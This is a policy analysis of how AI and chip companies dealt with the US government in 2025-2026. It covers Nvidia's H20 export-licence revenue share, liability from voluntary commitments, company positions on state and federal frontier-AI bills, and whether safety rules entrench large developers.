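Nvidia agreed to an explicit price for selling its H20 chip in China. In April 2025 the government began to require a licence to export the chip there, although Nvidia had designed it to comply with earlier limits. Nvidia wrote off about $4.5 billion in inventory and purchase commitments. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied against the restriction and met Trump, and in July the company announced that officials had promised it licences. In August it agreed to give the government 15 per cent of its revenue from H20 sales in China. Its rival AMD accepted the same share for a similar chip. Trump said he had first asked for 20 per cent.

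Whether Nvidia gained depends on what the licence is compared with. Suppose Nvidia could sell $10 billion of these chips and keep half of that as profit before paying the government. It would earn $5 billion with no restriction, nothing under a ban, and $3.5 billion with a licence that gives the government 15 per cent of sales. The licence would be a favour worth $3.5 billion compared with the ban, but it would leave Nvidia paying the government $1.5 billion more than under the rules before April 2025.

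Which description is right depends on whether the April restriction was justified. If the chips were dangerous in Chinese hands, giving the government a share of the revenue did not make them safer, and Nvidia obtained a relaxation that may have harmed the public. If they were harmless, the government created a problem and charged for removing it, much as McChesney described. Officials argued that the H20 was well behind Nvidia's best chips and that selling it would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. That argument could justify a licence, but it would not explain the fee.

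The deal was probably both a favour and an extraction, because Huang sought the change and officials used their control over it to obtain money. Unlike the payments in McChesney's examples, the money was meant for the Treasury rather than campaigns, although a president can still take political credit for it. The 15 per cent share probably raised little, since Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying the H20. In December 2025 Trump offered to allow sales of a stronger chip, the H200, for 25 per cent, so a company that pays once has no guarantee that the price will stay the same.

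Nvidia had a possible legal defence but little reason to use it. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the main export-control statute forbids fees for licence applications. But a company that won such a case might lose its licence, and few others could show the injury needed to sue. In January 2026 the administration found a firmer legal basis by imposing a 25 per cent tariff on certain advanced chips entering the United States, including H200s on their way to China.

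Nvidia may also face questions from Democrats, who have opened an investigation into the approval of chip sales to China. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale expects them to ask whether political or industry pressure influenced the licences. It also expects questions about companies' financial ties to the administration, including donations to Trump's White House ballroom, so payments or gifts that please current officials can later be used as evidence by others.

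### Promises that become liabilities

A voluntary commitment can have legal consequences even if it contains no penalties. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that misleads consumers about something important to them, and state attorneys general have similar powers. In 2012 the commission sued the hotel group Wyndham after hackers stole guests' card details, partly because Wyndham's privacy policy had promised better security than the company provided.

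An AI developer could face a similar claim if it advertised the outside auditor described in the White House accord without appointing one. Investors could sue if a false statement about safety controls inflated the share price, a risk that grows when a developer goes public. Someone injured by a model might cite the company's commitments as evidence of what reasonable care required. Courts don't usually treat a company's own standards as conclusive, but a jury may find it hard to excuse a developer that ignored them.

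Companies that agree on safety practices also have to consider antitrust law, and an official's encouragement is not a reliable defence. In the *Socony-Vacuum* case of 1940, the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of oil companies that had bought up surplus petrol to support prices. The companies argued that federal officials had known of and approved the plan, but the court held that informal approval gave no immunity. An agreement to test models for dangerous capabilities is much easier to defend than price-fixing, but one to delay releases or exclude certain competitors could be riskier.

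WilmerHale advises companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments, and to check that the commitments match what they tell Congress, regulators and state attorneys general. A developer might, for example, promise the White House that it can monitor its models closely, then tell a legislature that a monitoring requirement would be impossible to meet. After the Democrats' victory in November 2026, congressional investigators will be able to demand records of both statements.

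Vague promises are safer for the company because courts seldom treat a general aspiration as a factual claim. This gives lawyers a reason to remove the details that would make a commitment useful. Once made, a specific promise may be harder to abandon than the earlier theory of voluntary restraint suggests, because it stays on the public record after the officials who asked for it have left.

### When discretion becomes a liability

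Executive discretion is most dangerous to a company that depends on a single product officials can stop. Google could delay a model and still earn money from advertising, and Nvidia could sell its chips elsewhere while it negotiated over China. Anthropic had fewer alternatives when it lost its two best models in one evening. In the earlier model of expected gains, its loss from being out of favour had become much larger.

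The danger also grows when a product loses value faster than a company can get a hearing. Four weeks may be quick for a court, but it is much of the time a frontier model stays ahead of its rivals. A published standard that applied to every developer would help a company predict delays and prevent officials from singling it out, though it would not protect a company whose model failed the test.

Good relations with one office may do little for a company if another office can intervene. Anthropic had told the government about Fable in advance, but the Treasury and the Commerce Department still acted three days after the launch. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* reports that influence moved to these departments as Sacks and other technology advisers stepped back, and that Bessent and the national cyber director disagreed over who should lead.

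Political disfavour made matters worse for Anthropic. Sacks had accused it in October 2025 of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" because it supported AI regulation, and the Pentagon dispute deepened the hostility. This did not ruin the company, which by mid-June had raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, although Lin's injunction was by then protecting it from the harshest measures.

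OpenAI's experience suggests that the administration's favour offers only partial protection once a model is powerful enough to alarm security officials. The administration asked OpenAI to limit its launch, but gave Anthropic a 90-minute deadline. That difference matters, yet in late June the public could use neither OpenAI's GPT-5.6 nor Anthropic's Fable 5, which officials had forced off the market after its launch.

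## What laws have AI companies asked for or opposed?

In 2025, several leading AI companies defended voluntary arrangements with the White House and lobbied against new laws, as they would if they generally preferred executive discretion to statutes. But by the summer of 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had each published a plan for outsiders to examine frontier models before release, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported. The plans differed widely in how much power they gave the government, which matters because a company can call for regulation that is weaker than the law it would otherwise face.

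The table lists the main positions of seven companies. Entries marked "Reported" are lobbying or private drafts known from news reports. The other entries are public statements, agreements or lawsuits.

| Company | Licensing, audits or mandatory review | Disclosure laws | Preemption of state laws | Executive or voluntary review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | For licensing, May 2023; for mandatory review without a veto, June 2026 | Against California's SB 53, August 2025; for a federal version of the state laws, June 2026 | For, March 2025 and June 2026 | For a voluntary partnership, March 2025; for the June 2026 order |
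| Anthropic | For review with power to block, June 2026; for blocking only through a court, October 2026 (reported) | For SB 53, September 2025; for Illinois's SB 315, 2026 | Against a ten-year ban on state laws, June 2025; for overriding some of them, October 2026 (reported) | For the June 2026 order |
| Google | Against California's SB 1047 unless amended, 2024; for an industry-funded body, summer 2026 | Against New York's RAISE Act, 2025 (through trade groups) | For, 2025 | For the June 2026 order |
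| Meta | Concerns about SB 1047, 2024 | Qualified praise for SB 53, September 2025 | For, 2025 | Against the May 2026 draft order (reported; Meta disputes the timing) |
| xAI | Elon Musk for SB 1047, August 2024 | Sued over a California law on training data, December 2025 | No prominent statement | Testing agreement, May 2026; Musk against the May draft order (reported; he denies it) |
| Microsoft | For licensing, May 2023 | Against the RAISE Act, 2025 (through a trade group) | For, 2025 (reported) | Testing agreement, May 2026 |
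| Nvidia | No prominent statement | No prominent statement | For federal rules in place of state ones, December 2025 | For licences to sell chips in China, 2025 (reported) |

All of them except Microsoft also signed the White House accord of September 2026. A trade group represents many companies, so its opposition to a bill is weaker evidence of what any one company wants.

### From licensing to voluntary partnership

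In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked a Senate subcommittee for a strict law under which a new agency would license AI models above a certain level of capability and could revoke those licences. Microsoft endorsed licensing for the most capable models later that month. Congress was nowhere near passing such a law, so the companies risked little by endorsing it, and their endorsements are weak evidence of how hard either would have worked for one.

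The following year OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft endorsed a much milder bill, the Future of AI Innovation Act. It would have given the existing AI Safety Institute a basis in statute and directed it to develop standards and voluntary guidelines, according to Transformer's *Senate Commerce Committee advances*. The institute would have had no power to stop a model's release.

OpenAI's requests in 2025 closely fit the claim about discretion. In March it proposed to the White House a voluntary partnership between the federal government and AI companies, with relief from state laws. In May Altman told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous for the American lead in AI. In August the company asked California's governor to treat a developer as complying with the state's rules if it had a safety agreement with a federal agency or had joined a comparable scheme,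 such as the European Union's code of practice. OpenAI could then have satisfied a state statute through an agreement that it could leave and that officials could rewrite in private.

### The fight over state laws

The companies' interest in federal legislation grew largely because states were passing their own laws. California's legislature acted first, passing SB 1047 in 2024. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to write safety protocols, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down. Google and OpenAI opposed it, as did trade groups representing other large developers. Musk endorsed it. Anthropic asked for amendments, then wrote that the revised bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though it said it was not certain. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

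In 2025 many companies tried to stop state AI legislation altogether. The House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, and lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta reportedly pressed senators to keep it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the moratorium "too blunt" and asked Congress to make developers disclose their testing methods and plans for reducing risk, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, tried to save the moratorium with a compromise that protected state laws on child safety and the imitation of artists' voices. Republican Senator Marsha Blackburn backed out of the deal, PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* reports, and the Senate removed the moratorium from the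 bill.

Trump then tried to do some of the same by executive order. His order of December 11, 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, created a task force at the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. He also told the Commerce Department to identify laws that the department considered onerous, and threatened to withhold some federal funding from states that had them. He asked his advisers to draft a federal statute that would preempt such laws, and the White House published its recommendations in March 2026.

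The order was a poor substitute for a statute because each state law would remain in force until a judge blocked it or the state backed down. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act within days of the order, and Illinois passed a stricter law the following year. A developer that wanted reliable protection from state rules still needed an act of Congress, even with a friendly White House. Companies therefore have a motive to seek legislation regardless of their views on executive discretion.

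AI companies had more success at weakening state bills than at stopping them. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares nine sets of rules for frontier models and finds that the most demanding state bills failed, while modest ones that resembled existing industry practice became law. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. In July, legislators added a requirement to hire outside auditors, but they removed it before the final vote. The first version of New York's RAISE Act contained a similar requirement, but it met what CSIS calls "fierce opposition", and the signed version only requires developers to disclose whether they use outside auditors.

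Trade groups that represent Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft opposed New York's RAISE Act, and Anthropic's policy chief, Jack Clark, criticised it too. Their pressure may well have led New York to drop the audit requirement. But the governor also wanted the law to match California's, and few auditors had experience with frontier models. Dropping the requirement would count as weak capture only if audits would have done enough good to justify their cost.

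Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed, OpenAI opposed it, and Meta called it a step in the right direction once the legislature had approved it. After New York's governor signed the softened RAISE Act, OpenAI and Anthropic spoke well of it and asked for a federal law.

Illinois is harder to explain as a victory for industry. Its SB 315 requires annual independent audits from 2028, which no state had done before, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). Semafor reported in June that OpenAI and Anthropic supported the measure. Within the previous year, OpenAI had opposed a state law that did not require audits. It may have changed its mind about audits. It may also have decided that state laws were coming anyway and that Congress would be more likely to preempt them if the federal replacement were similar.

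### What the companies proposed in 2026

OpenAI published its federal plan, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, in early June 2026, and Altman went to Capitol Hill that week to promote it. Under the plan, which the company called "reverse federalism," Congress would adopt the main requirements of the California, New York and Illinois laws, then preempt state regulation of the same risks. Large developers would publish safety frameworks, pay for annual audits and submit new models to CAISI before release. They would not get blanket protection from lawsuits over severe harm.

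The review would be compulsory, but CAISI could not stop a release. The policy analyst Khan (2026) points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary that shares the plan's title, that a developer could also go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. If six models arrived at even intervals over 90 days, and CAISI had one team that took the full 30 days allowed for each review, the team could finish at most three reviews in that time, and developers could release the other models without a completed review. The law's strength would therefore depend on CAISI's budget, which Congress and the president decide every year.

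Khan also warns that preemption could take effect as soon as the law passed, while CAISI would still have to invent ways to measure some of the most serious dangers, such as a model escaping human control. If this took three years, the public would spend that time without the state laws or their full replacement. Congress could avoid the gap by delaying preemption until CAISI was ready, but companies would then have to comply with the state laws for longer.

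Her third concern is that OpenAI wants CAISI to develop its tests with the companies and update them as the technology changes. She argues that a body this free to revise its own standards is always open to influence from whoever has the most technical skill, usually a frontier developer. She would require public comment and written reasons for each change. Without these safeguards, companies could still bargain privately under a statute, much as they now do with the White House.

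Anthropic proposed a stronger regulator eight days later. Amodei compared it to the Federal Aviation Administration, which must certify an aircraft before it can carry passengers. The government would test the most powerful models and could block or reverse the release of any that failed. Two days after Anthropic published the plan, officials used export controls to force the company's newest models offline.

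Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, preferred a review body that industry would fund and the federal government would oversee. He based the idea on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. Developers would at first submit their models voluntarily, but they might later have to pass the review before selling them. Altman, Musk and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, praised the idea.

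It is easy to see why they praised the body, which could employ people who know frontier models well and would not depend on Congress for money. But the companies it judged would fund it, and nothing would bind them until someone made the reviews compulsory. Altman separately proposed an international forum, modelled on the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, that would certify countries as well as companies. Axios noted that critics feared all these plans would entrench the largest developers.

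Anthropic's private position later looked softer than its public one. On October 16 Politico published a confidential bill the company had been circulating in Congress. Under the bill, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026), the government could block a model only by convincing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Model evaluators would not need a licence, and the bill would override some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic replied that the wording on overriding state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

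Requiring a court's approval would protect companies from sudden orders like the one Anthropic received in June, but it would also make a real emergency harder to handle. The "imminent" requirement would be especially hard to meet, because officials might have good evidence that a model could help someone build a weapon but none that anyone was about to do so. Anthropic may have chosen this test because of its experience in June, or because it thought Republicans would not vote for a stronger one.

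### How the bills in Congress compare

Two bipartisan House proposals went further than OpenAI's plan in some respects. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act in early June (Office of Rep. Trahan, *The Great American AI Act*, 2026) and followed it with the FRONTIER Act in July.

Under the June draft, CAISI would license private auditors to inspect frontier developers. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* explains that developers would also have to publish a safety report before releasing a new frontier model and tell CAISI about accidents. Licensing gives the government a say in who is competent and independent enough to audit. Anthropic's leaked bill dropped that protection, although it would also have helped new evaluators enter a field that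 has very few.

The fine would be $1 million per violation. A developer that loses $500 million for each month of delay, as in the earlier example, would lose that much in about an hour and a half. Such a fine would deter a large company only if violations multiplied quickly or the publicity hurt its business. The Examiner nevertheless reported some industry pushback against the audits and the requirement to share data.

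The FRONTIER Act would make companies disclose more, and sooner. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, reports that the bill would cut the deadline for reporting an incident from 15 days to 72 hours, and that three of its four definitions of a "critical safety incident" do not require any harm to have happened. The bill would also create a public register of large frontier developers and have Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office, check every year whether auditors are still independent of the industry.

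*The FRONTIER Act* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Trahan, also limits its own scope. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity of the federal government and risks from information that anyone could find elsewhere. A dangerous but lawful military use of a model might therefore fall outside the definition.

OpenAI's plan would also require companies to publish information, but each developer would write its own report and decide what to leave out to protect security and trade secrets. Khan suggests filing a complete version with a regulator, which could check whether the omissions were justified. Outsiders would learn more under even the weaker statutory plans than they do from the White House's unpublished testing framework.

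The proposals differ most in how a company could challenge a decision. Under Anthropic's leaked bill, officials would have to go to court before blocking a model. A system like Hassabis's could let a developer appeal to the supervising agency and then to a court, as stockbrokers can. OpenAI's plan creates less need for an appeal because CAISI could not block anything. Under the House draft, a developer could normally contest a fine in court.

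Appeals matter even when officials can't block a release, because a bad test result can drive customers away. King & Spalding's *From voluntary engagement to mandatory access* describes another bill that would give the government 21 days to test a model but sets out no way to dispute the results. The bill also doesn't specify how a company would take part in a classified review.

The June draft would preempt state laws for only three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. In the earlier example of a benefit worth $30 million a year, three years of relief would be worth about $75 million today, a quarter of the value of permanent relief. A developer would have much more reason to lobby for permanent preemption. The time limit would also mean that companies could lose preemption if Congress found their conduct unsatisfactory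 and chose not to renew the law.

### The bill blocked on September 29

The strictest of these federal bills to reach the Senate floor was the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026. On September 29, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, a procedure that a single senator can stop. *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026) reports that Cruz objected, according to Warner's office. The bill was separate from the Secure AI Development Act, part of a package that Warner had announced in July (Office of Sen. Warner, 2026).

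Warner's September bill would have set up an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to write enforceable technical standards. It would have required developers to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release and to report incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours for incidents that posed an imminent threat to national security. Under the June executive order, the government requests up to 30 days' access, and companies can refuse.

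According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), Cruz, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, objected that the bill gave too much power to the board and the Commerce Department, and he wanted a role for "independent judges". He also wanted federal standards to deal with the patchwork of state laws, and warned against legislating hastily during a race with China. But he was working on his own catastrophic-risk bill with the Senate majority leader, John Thune, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat.

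Cruz's wish for independent judges resembles the court test in Anthropic's leaked bill. Anthropic may have written the test to win his support, he may have taken the idea from drafts in circulation, or they may have reached it separately, since judges are an obvious check on an agency. The public record does not show which happened, and it contains no proof that any company asked Cruz to object.

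Senators had been negotiating a bipartisan bill for weeks and were debating whether to let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters (2026), *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*). The draft would also override state laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Whoever enforced the statute would largely decide what counted as "reasonable steps", so it would have given the executive branch more discretion. But the talks had stalled by the day Warner sought his vote (Everett and Gold (2026), *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

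Safety and consumer groups wanted something closer to Warner's bill. In a September 16 letter, the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation joined Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and others in asking the Senate for binding standards set by government, mandatory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further (ARI 2026). OpenAI's plan is close to what these groups asked for on audits but falls short on state laws.

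The companies' voluntary promises also gave politicians something to cite in place of a law. Hours after Warner's attempt, House Speaker Mike Johnson left a White House lunch with technology executives and praised the industry's "statement of principles" without committing to any bill. Maxwell and colleagues' theory predicts this effect, but the episode is weak evidence that the promises changed anything, because Johnson might have been just as reluctant without them.

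### Did the midterms change the companies' positions?

The Democrats' victory in November 2026 should, in theory, have made companies more eager to turn their gains into law before Republicans lost control of Congress in January. A company that wanted broad preemption and light duties could expect worse terms after that.

The clearest changes came months before the election. Semafor reported that the industry began lobbying Congress harder barely a day after Trump signed the June order, when a Democratic victory was already possible. One person familiar with the industry's thinking said companies were growing impatient because states were "getting out ahead of the federal preemption". Many Democrats preferred to wait until after the election, when they might have more control over the legislation.

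OpenAI's plan is therefore consistent with an attempt to get a law passed before the politics became less favourable. The plan came before the government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 and before the export controls on Anthropic's models, so it cannot have been a response to either. State legislation explains the plan at least as well as the coming election does, because Illinois was about to require audits whatever happened in November.

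*The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* (Gold, 2026) reports that by early October, industry leaders were bracing for a Democratic Congress despite their warm reception at the White House. Two Democratic proposals gave them a good idea of what that Congress might want. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes a draft House bill that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers. On the same day, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee released her own framework for catastrophic risks.

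There is little public evidence of how companies changed their positions in the month after the election. Comparing their statements before and after November 3 could miss the election's effect, because companies that expected the result would have adjusted earlier. Anthropic's promise to narrow its preemption clause came before the vote and followed criticism from safety advocates.

The result may matter less than it seems, because Trump can veto bills until January 2029. Companies therefore have some protection against a very strict law, but they also have less hope of a very lenient one. A better test will be whether companies seek a preemption law before January, and whether those that asked for mandatory review in 2026 still support it once Democrats write the bill.

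### Which companies prefer discretion?

Nvidia best fits the claim that AI companies prefer executive discretion to statutes, at least for its own products. In 2025 it publicly opposed the GAIN AI Act, a bill that would have made chip makers serve American customers before selling advanced chips to China. Microsoft supported the bill because it buys those chips. Congress left the bill out of that year's defence legislation, and Nvidia continued to negotiate export licences with the administration, even when that meant giving up a share of its revenue. On state AI laws, however, its chief executive wanted a single federal standard, which only Congress could reliably provide.

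Meta's record suggests a preference for few rules of any kind. It raised concerns about SB 1047, supported preemption and, according to press reports that it disputes, helped stop even a voluntary testing order. A company that simply liked executive discretion would have had little reason to fight that order. Meta did sign the September accord, but the accord has no penalties, and Meta spoke favorably of SB 53 only after the bill had passed.

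OpenAI fits the claim in 2025 but much less well in 2026. It now wants a statute that requires reviews and audits but lets it release a model over the government's objections. Google is harder to place because Hassabis's plan would start with voluntary reviews and give industry a large role, but could become stricter than anything the White House has adopted. Microsoft supported licensing in 2023 and has since worked mostly through trade groups and voluntary agreements.

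Musk's positions follow no obvious pattern. He endorsed one of the strictest state bills in 2024. xAI later sued California over a law requiring developers to disclose information about their training data. In 2026, Musk reportedly opposed a voluntary federal scheme and then praised Hassabis's proposal. His personal views and his company's immediate interests probably explain these positions better than a general preference for statutes or executive discretion.

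Anthropic is the clearest exception. It asked Congress for mandatory disclosure in June 2025 and endorsed SB 53 that September, well before officials forced its models offline. It was already on poor terms with the administration, so the theory can partly explain its support for legislation. But a purely self-interested company would have little reason to propose, as Anthropic did in June 2026, that officials be able to block its models from the first day. Its October draft gave that decision to a court, and Anthropic had recently done better in court than with the Pentagon.

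Most of these companies want at least one statute, a federal law that would override state rules, and several will accept audits and public reports to get it. The record therefore does not support the claim that they generally prefer executive discretion to statutes. They have been much less enthusiastic about a law that would let officials stop a release. Only Anthropic publicly asked for that power to apply immediately, and it did so before it experienced the June shutdown.

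## Do rules protect large AI companies from competitors?

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both asked Congress to regulate companies like themselves. Critics suspect such rules would hurt smaller competitors more than the companies proposing them. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, repeated this charge in August, saying Anthropic was using fear of AI to get strict regulation that only it could easily comply with (Kahn, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that his company tries to write proposals that slow frontier developers and give smaller ones an advantage. Either man could be right about a particular rule, depending on how much it costs to comply and which companies have to pay.

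### How a costly rule can be profitable

A company can gain from a rule that raises its own costs if the rule raises its competitors' costs by more. In *Raising Rivals' Costs*, Salop and Scheffman (1983) contrasted this strategy with predatory pricing, in which a company sells at a loss to drive rivals out of the market and may never recover the money. Raising rivals' costs can be profitable immediately, even if no rival leaves the market, because rivals with higher costs produce less and the company can then charge more or sell more. One of their examples is a compulsory product standard that excludes rivals but costs the dominant company almost nothing.

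Their model has a dominant firm that sets the price and a fringe of small rivals that respond to it. Suppose a rule adds ΔMC to the fringe's cost of producing one more unit and ΔAC to the dominant firm's average cost. For small changes, the dominant firm gains if

[(1 − s)·e_S / ((1 − s)·e_S + e_D)] · ΔMC > ΔAC

where

- s is the dominant firm's market share;
- e_S is the percentage by which the fringe increases its output when the price rises by 1 per cent;
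- e_D is the percentage by which customers reduce their purchases when the price rises by 1 per cent.

The left side is how much the price would rise if the dominant firm kept its output the same. Suppose the firm has 60 per cent of the market, e_S is 2, and the rule adds $1 to its cost per unit and $4 to its rivals'. If e_D is 0.8, the price rises by $2 and the firm gains $1 on each unit. If customers are more willing to go without and e_D is 3.2, the price rises by only 80 cents and the firm loses 20 cents on each unit. AI developers would gain even less if customers could switch to models the rule doesn't cover, such as open models from abroad.

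Many AI safety rules impose fixed costs. An annual audit, for example, costs roughly the same however much the developer sells. Hviid and Olczak note in *Raising rivals fixed costs* that the traditional theory of raising rivals' costs concentrated on costs that vary with output. A fixed cost does not lead a surviving rival to sell less. It helps the dominant firm mainly by driving rivals out or discouraging new ones, a possibility Salop and Scheffman also recognised.

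Customers usually lose when a rule raises costs, but they can gain if it also makes the product more attractive to them. The economic model leaves out people who never bought the product, and safety rules are largely meant to protect them. A rule can therefore protect a large company from competition and still be worth having.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

Companies that want such a rule often have sincere allies. In 1983 Bruce Yandle, then executive director of the Federal Trade Commission, gave the classic illustration in *Bootleggers and Baptists*. Baptists supported laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported the same laws because the laws closed their legal competitors for a day. Regulators were content too, since the laws were easy to administer.

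Yandle at first believed that regulators imposed wasteful rules because they didn't understand economics. He changed his mind after he joined the government's Council on Wage and Price Stability in 1976 to review proposed regulations. He found that many regulators knew a good deal of economics, and that some industry representatives feared he would succeed in removing expensive rules. He concluded, much as Stigler had, that businesses often want regulation as protection. An early example was a clause in Magna Carta that required all cloth to match the dimensions used by London's weavers.

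An AI developer could benefit as the London weavers did if the law made that developer's safety policy the standard. The developer would already comply, while its rivals would have to change how they worked. The R Street Institute casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists of AI policy, whose warnings can help companies that want protection from competitors.

The comparison helps explain why some rules attract broad support, but it doesn't show that the Baptists are wrong. Bootleggers profited from limits on alcohol, but drinking did harm people. The theory also applies to campaigns against regulation. Someone who sincerely fears that safety rules would help China can be a useful ally to a developer that wants to avoid an audit. In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, Yandle called his original theory "perhaps novel but crude".

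### Compliance costs and thresholds

Suppose a law requires every AI developer to spend $10 million a year on audits, reports and staff. The cost would be 0.1 per cent of annual revenue for a company with revenue of $10 billion, but 20 per cent for one with revenue of $50 million. New York's RAISE Act spares smaller developers this expense by covering only those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The table shows how such a threshold changes the burden.

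| Annual revenue | Cost without a threshold | Cost with a $500 million threshold |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 20% of revenue | None |
| $400 million | 2.5% | None |
| $600 million | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| $10 billion | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The threshold exempts the smallest company, so the heaviest relative burden falls on companies just above it, which may be the large developers' most serious challengers. A company with a 10 per cent profit margin would need another $100 million in sales to recover the $10 million it has to spend once it crosses the threshold. It might prefer to stay below the threshold for a while or sell itself to a larger company. Legislators could reduce this problem by phasing in the duties as revenue grows.

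A revenue threshold can also exempt a dangerous model. A well-funded start-up could spend $2 billion on training and have almost no sales. A threshold based on computing power would cover that company, but might miss a later model that reached the same capabilities with less computation. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) points out that most risks vary continuously while thresholds draw sharp lines, so any threshold is a compromise between what matters and what officials can measure. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating large developers as companies instead of regulating particular models or uses.

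Direct compliance costs may be small relative to frontier developers' existing spending. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) predicts that compliance will cost a small fraction of what development costs. It notes that only a few companies can train frontier models, and that they do so only once or twice a year. If training costs $5 billion, a $10 million compliance programme adds 0.2 per cent. The paper proposes raising the computing threshold over time so that the rules still cover only a few systems.

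A crude threshold is more acceptable when the duties it triggers are light. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) defends thresholds based on cost or computing power for duties with little downside, such as registering a large model with the government. For rules that stop a company from deploying a model, it recommends careful cost-benefit analysis and criteria that officials can revise. This distinction seems right, because a mistaken ban can bankrupt a company with one product, whereas registering a model unnecessarily only adds some paperwork.

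The burden could be much heavier for downstream developers, the companies that adapt someone else's model. Suppose a firm spends $200,000 adapting a model for hospitals and the law requires a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the product is safe enough. If the safety case costs $100,000, it raises the project's cost by half. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) warns that such costs could keep firms out of the market or force them to leave, which would increase concentration. There may also be too few specialists to write safety cases for everyone, and a regulator that received thousands of safety cases would have less time to review each one.

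Penalties can also affect small companies more than large ones. A flat fine of $1 million is 2 per cent of a small company's $50 million revenue but only 0.01 per cent of a large company's $10 billion revenue. A law that exempts small developers from its duties also exempts them from the fines, but a law that covers all developers should link the maximum fine to revenue.

### Who gains from strict rules?

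People can accept that today's thresholds protect small firms and still fear that safety rules will entrench large developers, because legislators can lower a threshold later and successful start-ups grow past it. Delay may be a bigger problem than paperwork. Sacks predicted "long queues" of models waiting for government approval. A start-up with $12 million that spends $2 million a month would run out of money in six months. A two-month queue would use up a third of that time, while Google could wait much longer.

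In *Anthropic Armageddon*, Miller accuses Amodei of building a "protective moat" around his business and expects the next breakthroughs to come more from smaller developers than from established ones. In *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, Carney (2026) argues that large companies have no need to capture AI regulations because they created them. Advocates of open models also worry about rules that would require every developer to be able to withdraw its models. A developer can monitor or withdraw a model on its own servers but can't recall copies that other people have downloaded, so such a rule would in effect ban open models, however small the developer.

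Other critics think large companies gain most from weak or voluntary rules. Those companies already have the money, data and computing power, and unregulated competition won't necessarily take these advantages away. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* that the government's failure to regulate search engines, app stores and cloud services helped concentrate those markets, which AI companies now depend on. Even Amodei says AI's need for computing power naturally tends to concentrate economic power.

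Voluntary rules also let a large company choose promises it can easily keep. Yew and Judge's *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025) examines how companies can use privacy tools, evaluation methods and alignment techniques as "mechanisms of legal influence". A regulator that accepts such a technique as enough may never impose a stricter duty. Birhane and colleagues describe the influence of "Big AI" over regulation as a growing threat to the rule of law. The experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues also mainly feared weak or absent rules.

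California's failed bill SB 1047 is good evidence for this view. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* points out that much of the technology industry fought the bill even though it applied only to the largest companies and a very narrow class of advanced models. Companies that expected safety rules to protect them should have been more welcoming. But the large companies' opposition shows only that they thought this bill would do them more harm than good, not that they gain more than small firms do when there are no rules.

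Many safety advocates instead think that large AI companies resist well-designed rules because those companies bear most of the burden. Amodei notes that many of the rules Anthropic has supported exempt companies with low revenue or small training budgets, or cover only the most advanced models. Such rules don't raise small competitors' costs, so they give those competitors a slight advantage.

The theory of raising rivals' costs implies that large developers would lobby for low thresholds and for rules that cover open models. Their public positions have mostly been the opposite. OpenAI's 2026 plan puts its main duties on large developers, and Anthropic proposed covering only companies that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. This is considerable evidence against the claim that they designed these proposals to burden start-ups.

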